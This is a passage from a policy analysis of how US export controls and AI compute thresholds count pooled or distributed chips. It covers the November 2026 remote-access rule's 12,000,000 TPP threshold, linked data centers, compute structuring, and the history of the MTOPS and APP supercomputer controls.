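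A limit set as a percentage grows with the company. A company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in a single country, while one with 10,000 could have put 700 there. A yearly limit lets holdings grow over time, so a recipient who bought the maximum three years in a row would own about 5,100 H100s. The caps limited how fast hardware could build up in a country or company, but they did not depend on whether the chips could work together.

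The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

### Tiers for installations

In March 2026, Reuters reported on a draft US rule that counted chips by installation, with tiers at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. The draft exempted small installations whose buyers accepted software that stops chips from being linked into a larger cluster. US officials withdrew the draft on 13 March.

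A number of chips is easy to state and check, but the amount of computing it represents depends on the chip. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, while a thousand of Nvidia's newer B300s have 54 million, based on the figure of 54,000 per chip in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A tier defined by a number of chips therefore allows more computing with each new generation.

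A tier also requires a definition of "one installation", which matters more when small installations are exempt. Ten sites with 900 chips each could be ten small installations or parts of one large system. The software condition was presumably meant to settle this by stopping owners from later combining exempt chips into a larger system.

Earlier US export controls limited the speed of the links built into a chip, whereas this software would have restricted how a buyer could use them. Its effect would have depended on which links it controlled. Nvidia's partitions, for example, leave the data center's ordinary network open to data parallelism, and low-communication training works over much slower connections between sites. The software couldn't have blocked every connection, because the chips have to receive data and send back answers. It would have had to distinguish training traffic from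 other traffic, or limit the chips' outside traffic so tightly that exchanging updates took too long. Someone would also have had to check, for years after the sale, that the software was still running.

### Renting instead of buying

National caps and installation tiers do not show who uses the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips in the early 2020s, as US officials tightened controls on exports to China. According to the National Law Review, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in data centers in neighbouring countries.

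The bureau had long treated such renting as outside its rules, reasoning that a company that provides computing power does not send the user any goods, software or technology. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed the policy. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, while the bureau was still collecting comments. Its text uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", following a recent executive order.

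The rule added § 744.24 to the US export regulations. This section sets a threshold of "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'", as quoted in the National Law Review. Anyone sending advanced chips, or computers containing them, needs a licence if they know that the data center receiving them gives, or will give, certain companies access to this much computing power.

Section 744.24 covers companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The data center can be in any country except the United States. Chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so the section does not cover a Chinese company that rents them.

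### Twelve million TPP

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains aggregate TPP as the sum for all the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group. In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,840 TPP per chip ≈ 757.6

Access to 757 H100s is therefore just within the limit, and access to 758 exceeds it. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 bits gives a peak rate of 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take:

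10^25 FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s) ≈ 3.33 × 10^7 seconds, or 386 days

That is about 13 months at 40% utilisation, about eight and a half months at 60%, and just over two years at 20%. At 40%, a run as large as Meta's for Llama 3.1 405B would take four years, but one as large as the 2026 run that trained Covenant-72B over the internet would take less than three weeks.

The table compares the limits in the three rules, using H100s, 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

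| Limit | What it counts | H100s | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, small orders: 26,900,000 TPP | Chips one recipient gets in a year | 1,698 | 172 days |
| March 2026 draft: 1,000 chips | Chips at an installation | 1,000 | 292 days |
| March 2026 draft: 100,000 chips | Chips at an installation | 100,000 | 3 days |
| March 2026 draft: 200,000 chips | Chips at an installation | 200,000 | 1.5 days |
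| November 2026 rule: 12,000,000 TPP | Computing power that listed companies can use | 757 | 386 days |

It takes fewer of the newer chips to exceed the threshold. The National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s, 223 B300s or 574 of AMD's MI325X are enough. A buyer of whole racks would exceed it with five GB200 NVL72s, but not with four. An H200 counts the same as an H100 although it has more memory. § 744.24 does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

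WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much without a licence. But the two figures measure different things. The Diffusion Rule counted each year's new deliveries to a recipient, no matter who used the chips. The November rule counts all the computing power available to listed companies, including from chips delivered in earlier years. A data center with 100,000 H100s is below the threshold if listed companies have access to only 700 of them.

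It is less clear whether to add up the access of several customers. In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others for "companies". Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site. Together they have access to 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold, but each has only 6.3 million.

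"Access" is also hard to measure in a cloud where software assigns chips on demand. A customer might reserve 500 H100s, use 700 in its busiest hour and be allowed up to 2,000. Only the 2,000 figure exceeds the threshold. It is also the best guide to what the customer could train, but a bill would show only the chips reserved or used.

### Linked data centers

The 12,000,000 TPP can be at one data center or spread across "linked data centers". The National Law Review quotes the rule as including "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure". WilmerHale describes linked data centers as separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes them similarly, as sites connected to operate as a single pooled resource.

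This test depends on how the sites operate, whereas the test in the 2023 executive order depended on where the machines were and how fast their links ran. Suppose a cloud company rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand to the same Chinese customer. If the sites are independent, each provides 6.3 million TPP and neither exceeds the threshold. If the company runs them as one pool, they provide 12.7 million TPP together and both are covered, however far apart they are.

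Published accounts of the definition of linked facilities differ by one word. Morrison Foerster describes the facilities as sharing resources, balancing workloads *and* replicating data as a unified whole, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the same three functions with *or*.

If the rule says "or", two sites that only keep backups of each other's data might count as linked, although their operator could use the phrase "as a unified whole" to argue that they don't. If it says "and", some sites that train a model together might not count, because pipeline parallelism may not involve replicating any data. The full copies of a model used in data parallelism are arguably replicated data. Anyone applying the rule should check which word § 744.24 uses.

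Sites with different owners are a harder case. Participants in the Covenant-72B run shared a workload, but each controlled their own machines. No single operator could move jobs between sites or would necessarily know how many chips the others had. A rule for "a unified whole" fits a cloud company with a common control system much better than a group like this. It is also uncertain whether American chips count towards the total when a foreign site is linked to one in the United States.

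An inspector applying the definition would need the same kind of operating records as for a test of joint use, because two sites that are separate during an inspection may be linked a week later.

### Customers behind the customer

The rule covers direct and indirect access. A Chinese company that rents chips from a data center in Malaysia has direct access. Indirect access involves an intermediary, and the bureau interprets it broadly. According to the bureau's explanation, quoted by Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a listed company, takes part in that training, or provides models to the company.

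A company can provide a model to a listed company without training anything for it. If a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s and sells access to its chatbot to a Chinese company, the data center may need a licence. The start-up may earn only a small part of its income from that customer, and it is unclear whether all 1,000 chips would count or only the share serving it.

The one exception is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. The data center must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to the bureau. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

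A sender needs a licence under § 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which in US export law includes being aware of a high probability of that use. A sender can't protect itself by not asking, because the rule calls for it to obtain the data center's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. The National Law Review reports that the bureau wants to prevent companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If a data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the sender has knowledge unless the sender resolves the doubt before shipping.

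These checks rely on contracts and ownership records, which a chip seller can obtain more easily than a map of the network. But the seller relies on the data center for information about its customers, and the data center relies on those customers to say whom they serve. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give companies the right to that information.

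### When the use changes but the chips stay put

The licensing duty continues after delivery. WilmerHale quotes the bureau as treating a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence. The duty falls on whoever has the chips or is responsible for them, including an operator that had no part in importing them. A second National Law Review article (2026) adds that exporters who ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this duty.

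Composable hardware makes such changes easy. When a job for a local bank ends, the controller can assign the same GPUs to a Chinese company within minutes, without recabling. If that raises the total for listed companies above 12,000,000 TPP, the operator may have made a transfer that required a licence. Officials can't review an application in the time it takes to start a job, so the operator would need to build the limit into its scheduling software. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on reporting clusters, by contrast, did not clearly cover changes made by software.

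The rule gives a transition period to data centers that were providing "significant" computing power to listed companies before publication. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". On this wording, applying by that date is not enough. WilmerHale note that the rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, although the bureau seems to have the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in mind. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say it is unclear which existing arrangements get the 90 days. Shipments already on their way had a separate 30-day grace period.

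The public has 60 days to comment, and companies have to comply in the meantime. Morrison Foerster give the comment deadline as 19 January 2027, while Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives 18 January. The sixtieth day is the 18th, which is a federal holiday, so the 19th is probably correct. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects for comment.

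### The first arguments about the rule

The government defends the new control by arguing that renting had made the existing ones easy to avoid. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says that remote access through third countries must not circumvent limits on chip sales. In the rule itself, it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". If a Chinese company can't buy 1,000 H100s because of what it might train on them, it makes little sense to let the company train the same model on 1,000 rented ones.

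The bureau also says that the rule prevents restricted uses of chips at a level of computing power that could train or run advanced models. Twelve million TPP is more than enough to run most models and to fine-tune large ones. It is a cautious threshold for training frontier models from scratch, since a customer just below it would need over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. A lower threshold covers more companies that don't aim to train frontier models, but it also leaves a safety margin in case customers combine chips from several suppliers.

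Critics have focused more on the rule's legal basis than on its threshold. WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the authority to regulate the provision of computing power, which it had long described as a service outside the export rules. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this power, but Congress has not passed it. The dispute is over whether the rule regulates a service or the use of exported goods. If a court took a narrower view of the bureau's authority, the duties of operators whose chips are already abroad would seem more vulnerable than the requirement that sellers get a licence before shipping new ones.

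A second objection is that the bureau applies its interpretation to past exports. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China or another listed country. The bureau now says this requirement always covered chips whose main remote user was such a company, with more than half of a data center's total computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review ridicules the claim that a ban had existed for years without companies noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about earlier arrangements "contestable".

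On this reading, the older control measures a customer's share of a data center's computing power, while the new one measures the amount the customer has, and the two can give opposite results. If a Chinese company rents all 100 H100s at a small data center, it has well over half of the computing power there, but only 1.6 million TPP. If it rents 10,000 of the 100,000 H100s at a large one, it has a tenth of the computing power, but 158 million TPP. The older control could cover the first arrangement and the new one the second. A share is a poor measure of training capacity because it depends mostly on the size of the data center.

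The bureau issued the rule, but according to the press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. WilmerHale read this as a sign that agencies disagreed about the rule.

On 1 December 2026, Holland & Knight described the rule as in force and listed a new licence requirement for chips sent to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The bureau's own summary lists new licence requirements only for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for US-headquartered companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the president has spoken of limits on data centers that US companies run abroad, so further restrictions are possible.

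## Where do these counts miss pooled hardware, and where do they count too much?

The rules on clusters and the rules on customers can give different answers about the same chips. Four lawful arrangements, each with ordinary business or scientific reasons behind it, show where they disagree:

- Single hall: one company runs 120,000 H100s in one hall, on one network.
- Three campuses: the same company has 40,000 H100s on each of three campuses, links them with fibre and trains one model on all of them.
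- Shared hall: a cloud company owns a hall with 120,000 H100s and rents it to twelve tenants. Each tenant has 10,000 chips and can't use anyone else's.
- Consortium: 40 laboratories with 8 H100s each train one model together over ordinary internet connections.

The table shows how much hardware can work on one model in each arrangement. The last column gives the time to perform 10^26 operations, the executive order's reporting threshold for most training runs. It assumes 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and no loss from distance.

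| Arrangement | H100s that can train one model | Combined peak rate | Combined TPP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single hall | 120,000 | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 1.9 billion | 24 days |
| Three campuses | 120,000 | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 1.9 billion | 24 days |
| Shared hall, one tenant | 10,000 | 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 158 million | 292 days |
| Consortium | 320 | 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 5.1 million | 25 years |

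The next table shows what each rule would cover if each link between the campuses carries 400 gigabits per second. For the export rule, suppose the chips are in Malaysia and a Chinese company uses all of them, except in the shared hall, where the company is one of the twelve tenants.

| Rule | Single hall | Three campuses | Shared hall | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Yes | No: separate sites | Yes, the whole hall | No: too small, slow links, separate sites |
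| SB 1047 (2024) | Yes | Yes, if the fibre is "data center networking" | Yes, the whole hall | No: too small, slow links |
| Commerce Department proposal (2024) | Yes | Yes, if the fibre is "data center networking" | Yes, the whole hall | No: too small, slow links |
| Draft treaty (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes, the whole hall | Yes: joint use |
| Export rule (November 2026) | Yes | Yes | Only the Chinese tenant's 10,000 chips | No: too small |

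The boundary of a cluster matters most when the whole cluster is above the threshold but its parts are below it. At 16 bits, about 101,000 H100s reach 10^20 FLOP/s. A total of 120,000 exceeds that, but a campus of 40,000 or a tenant's 10,000 does not. The export rule's threshold is only 757 H100s, and each campus has more than fifty times that many, so nobody has to decide whether the campuses are linked.

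### Three campuses, one training run

The executive order's place test undercounts the company with three campuses. It treats them as three clusters of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s each, so the company has nothing to report, even though with good links it can train the same model as the owner of the single hall in nearly the same time.

A national border can split a count just as a site boundary can. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the top tier of the withdrawn March 2026 draft applied to 200,000 or more Nvidia GB300 chips deployed by one organisation in one country. The draft would therefore have counted an organisation's campuses together only if they were in the same country.

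The AI Diffusion Rule's caps also counted chips by country. If all the chips are in one country, the single hall, the three campuses and the shared hall each add 1.9 billion TPP to its total. Rearranging the chips within the country can't lower that total, but the total doesn't show how many of them can train together.

Neither SB 1047 nor the Commerce Department's proposal explicitly tests where hardware is located, so whether they count the three campuses as one cluster depends on the speed of the links between them. At 400 gigabits per second, the campuses form one cluster under both. At 200, they form one under SB 1047 and three under the proposal, and at exactly 100 they form three under both. Training is much less sensitive to link speed. The 405-billion-parameter model that Charles and colleagues simulated needed only 13 gigabits per second when data exchanges were infrequent. Campuses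 with links too slow to count as one cluster under either definition could therefore still train one model together, with some loss of quality.

The result can also depend on the number format and on whether sparsity is counted. The Commerce Department's definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Commerce BIS Proposes Rule to Require Reporting from Companies*, counts "integer or floating-point operations" without naming a bit length. A campus of 40,000 H100s performs at most 4.0 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits and 7.9 × 10^19 at 8 bits, both below the threshold. But the executive order, unlike the 2024 proposal, did not exclude the higher rate with sparsity. At 8 bits with sparsity, each campus reaches 1.6 × 10^20, so the company has to report three clusters instead of none.

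### Twelve tenants in one hall

For the shared hall, by contrast, the three US definitions of a cluster overstate the computing power any one tenant can train with today. They treat the hall as one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, although no tenant can use more than a twelfth of that for training.

This result depends on who owns the chips, because whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster must report it. The cloud company possesses all 120,000 chips. If the tenants instead owned their servers and rented only space, power and cooling, the building and hardware would be the same, but nobody would possess more than 10,000 chips, and arguably nobody would have a cluster to report.

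It is also debatable whether the tenants' machines are "transitively connected". Cables and switches join them, but software blocks the traffic between tenants. None of the three US definitions mentions software barriers. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests counting what the hardware could do if the operator removed those barriers.

The operator may well remove the divisions between tenants. When the tenancies end, the cloud company can turn the shared hall back into a single hall without moving any cables, so a count that was too high may become accurate within a month. The 2024 proposal (Federal Register, 2024) made some allowance for such changes. Besides asking for six-month plans, it required a company that no longer met the reporting requirements to keep filing until it had submitted seven quarterly reports with no changes, which takes almost two years. Even if dividing the hall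 took it out of the definition, its owner would still have to report during that period.

The November 2026 export rule comes closest to measuring what a tenant can train. It counts the computing power available to the Chinese tenant, 158 million TPP, and excludes the other eleven tenants unless they are also restricted companies. A change of use can require a licence even if the chips don't move, so the count can change when the tenancies do, but only if the operator keeps accurate customer records. An inspector counting the whole hall needs only a list of the chips.

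Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also find it unclear whether to add together the access of separate restricted tenants. The answer makes no difference when each tenant has 10,000 chips, because each restricted tenant is far above the threshold alone. But it could determine whether the operator of a hall with hundreds of small tenants needs a licence.

How much harm an overcount does depends on what the threshold triggers. Under the 2024 proposal, an overcount meant quarterly paperwork. Under the draft treaty, chips above the limit have to be in a monitored facility. If each of the twelve tenants had just one server with 8 H100s, the hall would contain 96, six times the treaty's limit. The tenants would come under international monitoring because they share a building, even though each is within the limit on its own.

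### Forty laboratories

Only the draft treaty covers the consortium. The executive order excludes it by location and link speed, but its size alone would exclude it, since 320 H100s reach only 0.3% of the order's threshold. US officials wanted information about the largest models and the hardware to train them. The consortium would need 25 years to perform 10^26 operations, so excluding it doesn't undermine that purpose. But the location test would still treat the sites as separate if the consortium were much larger.

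The consortium is also too small to reach the export rule's threshold. Even if a Chinese company could use all of the consortium's chips, they would provide 5.1 million TPP, less than half the threshold, so it makes no difference whether the 40 laboratories count as linked data centers.

The treaty's threshold is low enough that dividing hardware between sites matters. The 40 laboratories each have 8 H100-equivalents, half the permitted 16, but together they have 320, or 20 times the limit. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^24 operations, the level at which the treaty bans a training run, in about three months. A treaty that counted hardware only by site would permit all 40 sites and fail to cover the run.

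The treaty's joint-use test prevents that undercount if someone knows about the joint run. An inspector who visited one laboratory would find eight chips and no violation. The evidence of the joint run is in the consortium's agreements and operating records. An open research project would probably publish much of this evidence, but its members might not realise that they had to declare an arrangement of eight chips per site.

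### One coordinator or none

A company with three campuses knows how many chips it has, but each laboratory in a consortium may know only its own number. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose separate terms for these two situations, because policy writers often confuse them. In distributed training, a central organisation coordinates work at several distant sites. In decentralised training, a community contributes the hardware and works without central coordination.

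Kryś and colleagues sort training runs by the number of contributors and the number of locations. xAI trained Grok 3 as one company in one place, like the owner of the single hall. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 as one company at several sites, like the owner of the three campuses. INTELLECT-1 had many contributors in many places, like the consortium. The paper marks the remaining combination, many contributors in one place, as hypothetical. The shared hall would be an example only if its tenants trained a model together.

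The consortium doesn't quite fit the definition of decentralised training if one laboratory leads it. Kryś and colleagues explain that most such networks still have some central element, such as a server that combines the updates or an organisation that assigns the work. They knew of no fully decentralised training system as of mid-2025, although some developers were aiming for one.

Whether a distributed training job has a coordinator may matter more to someone drafting a rule than how far apart the sites are. A rule can require the coordinator to report the total across all sites. If there is no coordinator, it is unclear who should report, and Kryś and colleagues warn that a government may also have no obvious point at which to intervene.

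### Compute structuring

Compute structuring means dividing a training run or its hardware so that each part stays below a threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares it to structuring in finance, where people split a large transaction into smaller ones to avoid a reporting requirement. U.S. banks, for example, must report cash deposits above $10,000. A customer who splits $30,000 into four deposits of $7,500 to avoid the report commits a crime, even if the money was honestly earned.

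The comparison with split bank deposits explains the weakness of a threshold that applies to each part separately, but it has limits. Splitting a deposit doesn't change the total, whereas a divided training run usually needs more time or computation to produce an equally good model. Banking rules also partly remedy the problem by requiring a bank to add up a customer's cash deposits on the same day. The executive order had no such step for hardware at separate sites, though the export rule's test for linked data centers comes closer.

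Structuring also depends on intent. Financial structuring is a crime because of its purpose, and Seferis and Fist likewise define compute structuring as splitting or changing work in order to avoid regulation. But a company may build three campuses because it can't get enough electricity in one place, and laboratories may form a consortium because none of them can afford more chips. The executive order undercounts the three campuses by the same amount whatever the owner's motive, so an undercount isn't evidence of structuring. A rule that punished only deliberate splitting would not fix undercounts that arise for other reasons.

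Kryś and colleagues think low-communication training has made one form of structuring much more feasible, because parts of a run can proceed in parallel at different cloud companies. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it, but they expect it to be hard to detect unless cloud companies share information. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, regulators lack independent technical checks, including for training spread across reporting boundaries.

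### Do thresholds still work if training spreads out?

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argues that compute thresholds probably won't work for much longer. He wrote *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, after the veto of SB 1047. Ball calls any training across several data centers "decentralized", so his argument covers both the three campuses and the consortium.

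Ball also argues that a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers as computing gets cheaper. If lawmakers raise it, they miss newer models that reach the same abilities with less computation. Ball puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters and says that models with 8 billion matched it on key benchmarks 18 months later. Dividing a run can also defeat a rule that requires data centers to check the identity of customers who use more than a certain amount of computing, because customers can stay below the stated amount at each data center.

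Ball said he didn't know whether developers could split a run between data centers with different owners, how many sites they could use, how far apart the sites could be, or whether different types of chip could work together. Later runs provide partial answers. INTELLECT-1 used hardware from 30 providers and trained on three continents, and Google has combined two generations of its own chips in one run. These runs were small by frontier standards, and even the larger Covenant-72B used about a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP.

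His criticism applies more strongly to hardware thresholds than to run thresholds. If a company moves the chips from a single hall to three campuses, the executive order's definition of a cluster no longer covers them. But a developer still has to report a run of 10^26 operations wherever the chips are, though a regulator may find it harder to notice if the developer doesn't. Customer checks at each data center have the same weakness as hardware thresholds, because each operator sees only its own share of the work.

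Kryś and colleagues draw a milder conclusion from the same technical progress. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but a developer still needs as many of them. The largest companies can also adopt any method that works well for small groups, and they already have far more hardware. High-bandwidth memory, often almost half the cost of the most advanced accelerators, is another barrier to newcomers. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls to remain relevant.

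Seferis and Fist's argument also depends heavily on cost. They put the cost of training a frontier model at about $100 million and assume that fewer than ten cloud companies could host such a run. They think regulators could probably detect compute structuring because they would have so few companies to watch. This depends on cloud companies reporting large jobs to one another or to a central body, which they were only partly doing. Seferis and Fist also doubted that low-communication training would work at frontier scale, citing experiments on models with up to about a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has 72 times as many, which weakens their reason for doubt, but it is still unclear whether the method works at frontier scale.

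A developer who spread a run across eight groups, with links like those in the Covenant-72B run, could also lose more than a third of the training capacity that the same chips would have at one site. Each site needs technicians, a power supply, network contracts and spare parts, so more people know about the project and more companies keep records of it. The chips cost the same wherever they go, and a purchase of 120,000 H100s, almost $4 billion at mid-2025 prices, would be hard to overlook.

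Hardware divided among large sites also remains visible. Each of the three campuses has four times the 10,000 chips that the treaty's drafters think are probably easy to find. The executive order would not have counted these campuses as a reportable cluster, but officials could still have known about them. But Rahman warns that developers could arrange their hardware to escape registration and monitoring, and argues that rules must be designed to detect and prevent this.

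According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds will remain effective only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and the models that developers can train below the threshold are not dangerous. The evidence on cost and visibility supports the first condition for the largest models. Ball's example of the 8-billion-parameter models concerns the second, and counting hardware better would not help if that condition failed.

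The first condition is more secure at higher thresholds. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to require approval under the draft treaty and about half the level at which the treaty would ban training, yet each participant needed only a few servers. So far, only large sites have been shown to reach 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet grew 20-fold a year. At that rate, such runs would reach 10^26 FLOP less than two years after Covenant-72B, though Epoch AI doubts that the trend will last.

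## What happened when earlier export controls counted processors or limited their links?

Some earlier U.S. export controls depended on how processors were connected. In the 1990s, officials rated each supercomputer separately and did not add up the performance of ordinary computers joined by a network. In October 2022, the United States restricted AI chips only if they were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly, and Nvidia soon sold versions with slower links.

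### How officials rated a supercomputer

The Commerce Department began rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) in 1991, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Officials called the rating composite theoretical performance (CTP). *Category 4*, the part of the US control list that covers computers, set out the method used before 2006:

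1. Find each processor's rate, in millions of operations per second.
2. Multiply it by 1/3 + (bit length ÷ 96). This factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers.
3. Add up the processors, starting with the fastest, and multiply every result after the first by a discount C.

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

TP is a processor's result from step 2. If the processors share memory, C is 0.75. Otherwise C starts at 0.75 and falls to 0.60 after the 32nd processor, 0.45 after the 64th and 0.30 after the 256th. Links slower than 20 megabytes per second (MB/s) reduce C further, except for the first dozen processors if they are fast enough.

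The table applies the formula to 256 processors that each perform a billion 64-bit operations per second, or 1,000 MTOPS.

| How the 256 processors are joined | CTP in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| One machine with shared memory | 192,250 |
| One machine with separate memories and links of 20 MB/s or more | 129,850 |
| One machine with separate memories and links of 10 MB/s | 69,550 |
| 256 workstations on a local network | 1,000 each |

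GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that in January 2002 the president announced a limit of 190,000 MTOPS for countries such as China, India and Russia. Only the first machine in the table exceeds it. The workstations still count as 1,000 MTOPS each because, under the rules, exporters were not to add up the performance of processors connected by local or wide area networks, or by any connection "implemented by 'software'".

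The formula also depended on whether processors shared memory, a distinction that computer makers were blurring. In a machine with non-uniform memory access (NUMA), every processor can use all of the memory but reaches some parts faster than others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) added guidance on how to calculate CTP for these machines. A CXL pool would raise a similar question.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

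Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart examined the controls in *Building on the Basics* (1995), which influenced the Clinton administration's changes to them. A follow-up with Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), examined whether the premises behind the controls still held: that important national security problems required high-performance computers, that countries of concern could pursue those problems, and that the computers had features that made effective control possible.

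The last premise sets a minimum for any useful threshold, because restricting machines that buyers can easily get elsewhere achieves little. In 1998, GAO reported that the earlier study had found controls below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive and increasingly ineffective. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart also warned that clustering would make the controls less effective.

In January 1996, the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia was 7,000 MTOPS. It had risen to 28,000 by August 2000, and the limit announced in 2002 was 190,000, or 27 times the 1996 level. Officials largely raised the limit to keep pace with the market. For example, they chose 28,000 because they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months.

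Clusters had already exceeded that limit. GAO found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and it called controlling individual machines "ineffective". Its report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, one of the countries subject to the 28,000 MTOPS limit.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that these clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel machines with separate memories. The clusters also took more manual work to run, and some tasks couldn't be divided among computers. GAO accepted that limits on single machines might still be useful for such tasks. But joining the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost, similar to Pilz and colleagues' estimate for upgrading a modern AI system's network.

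Raising the limit to match the market also released machines with known military uses. The 1998 study listed 172 military applications that had run on computers rated at up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the August 2000 change opened to civilian buyers. The study described MTOPS as only a rough indication of what a computer could do.

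Commerce's technical advisers considered counting processors instead. This would have been simpler, and officials wouldn't have had to change the limit whenever processors became faster. But the advisers thought a count would be no more accurate than MTOPS, and the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. Counting modern accelerators raises the same problem when one package contains several dies.

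GAO also heard a proposal to control the equipment that joined computers. Government and industry specialists objected that this equipment was cheap and available around the world. Controls would have worked only if all of it came from the United States or countries that enforced the same rules.

### Adjusted peak performance

In 2006, the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP). The formula came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives it as:

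APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate for numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

The new limit was 0.75 WT. A machine with ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion operations per second, and one with vector processors at 0.83 trillion. The bureau wanted to restrict specialised supercomputers, which it considered more important for national security, without also restricting machines built from mass-market parts.

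Weak connections do not lower APP. All three single machines in the table have an APP of 0.077 WT, about a tenth of the limit, regardless of their memory or links. The bureau reported that earlier proposals to include memory or link bandwidth, or simply to count processors, had raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

The new formula also excluded computers joined by local networks, so it left the problem of clusters unsolved. Officials accepted that they couldn't control such systems. The bureau explained that the 0.75 WT limit took account of Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts, which were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The bureau expected applications to export high-performance computers to fall by about 90%.

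Another reason APP is a poor measure of training capacity is that it counts only operations of 64 bits or more. An accelerator that can't calculate with 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it trains models with 16-bit numbers. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's definitions for computers still included APP, with the same 64-bit rule.

### Links between computers in Category 4

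Category 4 also covers parts and equipment for joining computers, so an item can be controlled because of the machine a buyer could build with it. In the 2006 version, entry 4A003.c restricts electronic assemblies designed to combine processors into a machine above the APP limit, even if the assemblies are shipped separately. A lower tier of controls applies to assemblies designed for configurations of 16 or more processors.

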